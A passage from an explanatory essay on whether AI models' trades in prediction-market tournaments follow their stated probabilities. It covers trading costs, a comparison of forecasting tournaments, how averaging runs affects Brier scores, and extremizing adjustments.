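The same models lost only about 1.1% on average on Polymarket, where they traded for the last four weeks and could search for markets themselves. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the models chose better markets or found better prices. The models also traded less on Polymarket, and one made no trades, which must have limited the losses.

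These losses are weak evidence of whether the models acted on their beliefs. A model with accurate beliefs can lose money to trading costs. Zhang and colleagues note that prices for buying and selling often differ by 2 to 5 cents, so a model that buys a contract at 50 cents and can resell it at 48 is down 4%. Trading costs probably don't explain all the losses, since Grok 4.1 Fast traded least on Kalshi and lost most. But it could have lost because it acted on bad forecasts or because it ignored good ones.

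A trade can also reflect an expected price change rather than a belief about the event. The prompt suggested making money either by holding a contract until the event is decided or by reselling it when its price moves. A model that thinks an event is 30% likely may sensibly buy at 40 cents if it expects the price to reach 45.

A test of belief and choice needs the model's own probability and its own trade on the same event. None of the main tournaments scores both:

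| Tournament | What the model submits | Who chooses the bets |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Probabilities | Nobody |
| Metaculus | Probabilities | Nobody |
| Foresight Arena | Probabilities | Nobody |
| Prophet Arena | Probabilities | A formula |
| Prediction Arena | Trades | The model |

Prediction Arena comes closest to testing whether a model's trades follow its stated probabilities. Its prompt tells models to estimate a probability before betting on an outcome, and Zhang and colleagues kept the full reasoning, so someone could extract those probabilities and compare them with the trades. To keep the model from reusing a number it has just written, an organiser could instead ask a separate copy of it for a probability just before each trade, with the same news and price in its prompt. The analysis should include only contracts the model intends to hold until they resolve. Such a test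 would extend Pal and colleagues' one-off bets on Metaculus questions to current models, live prices and real money.

Results from different tournaments also shouldn't be combined, because the models, events and information all differ. For example, GPT-5's good Brier score on Prophet Arena and GPT-5.2's losses on Kalshi don't together show that OpenAI's models fail to act on what they know.

### Whose credence is a combined forecast?

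Most of the leading entries use several models or run one model several times. Metaculus's own bots run the same prompt five times and combine the answers. In Cassi AI's system, several models make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final number.

The average of several forecasts almost always scores better than the forecasts do on average. Suppose three runs put the chance of rain at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If it rains, their average forecast of 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.09, while the three runs' scores average 0.117. If it stays dry, the average forecast scores 0.49 and the runs' scores average 0.517. The improvement is 0.027 in both cases. It equals the variance of the three forecasts, so it isn't evidence that any of the runs had a credence of 0.7. An average of poor forecasts can still be poor. In Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored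 −12.08 against the professionals.

If all three runs come from one model, 0.7 summarises what that model tends to say about rain, but the model may not bet like an agent with a credence of 0.7. If it acts on whatever it concludes in each run, it will accept a bet with a threshold of 0.8 a third of the time, while the agent will always refuse. If the runs come from three different models, 0.7 is more like a group forecast, and perhaps only one of the models holds it. Cassi's final number is easier to attribute to a single model, because one model produces it after reading the others' arguments. An experimenter could offer that model a bet in the same context.

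Developers may also adjust a forecast with a formula. A common one multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant to push forecasts away from 50%. With a constant of 2, odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, and a forecast of 0.7 becomes 0.84. In a Metaculus survey, bot makers disagreed about whether such adjustments help. When an adjustment does help, the credit belongs partly to the developer, who chose the constant by looking at past outcomes.

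The adjusted number could still be closer to whatever guides the model's choices, for example if training has taught the model to state cautious probabilities. The experimenter can check by offering the model a choice between a prize if it rains and an 80% chance of the same prize. Choosing the prize for rain fits a credence of 0.84, and choosing the known chance fits 0.7. If a program places bets using the adjusted forecast, 0.84 guides the choices of the whole system. The functional credence would then belong to the model and the program together, even if the model would turn down the same bets on its own.
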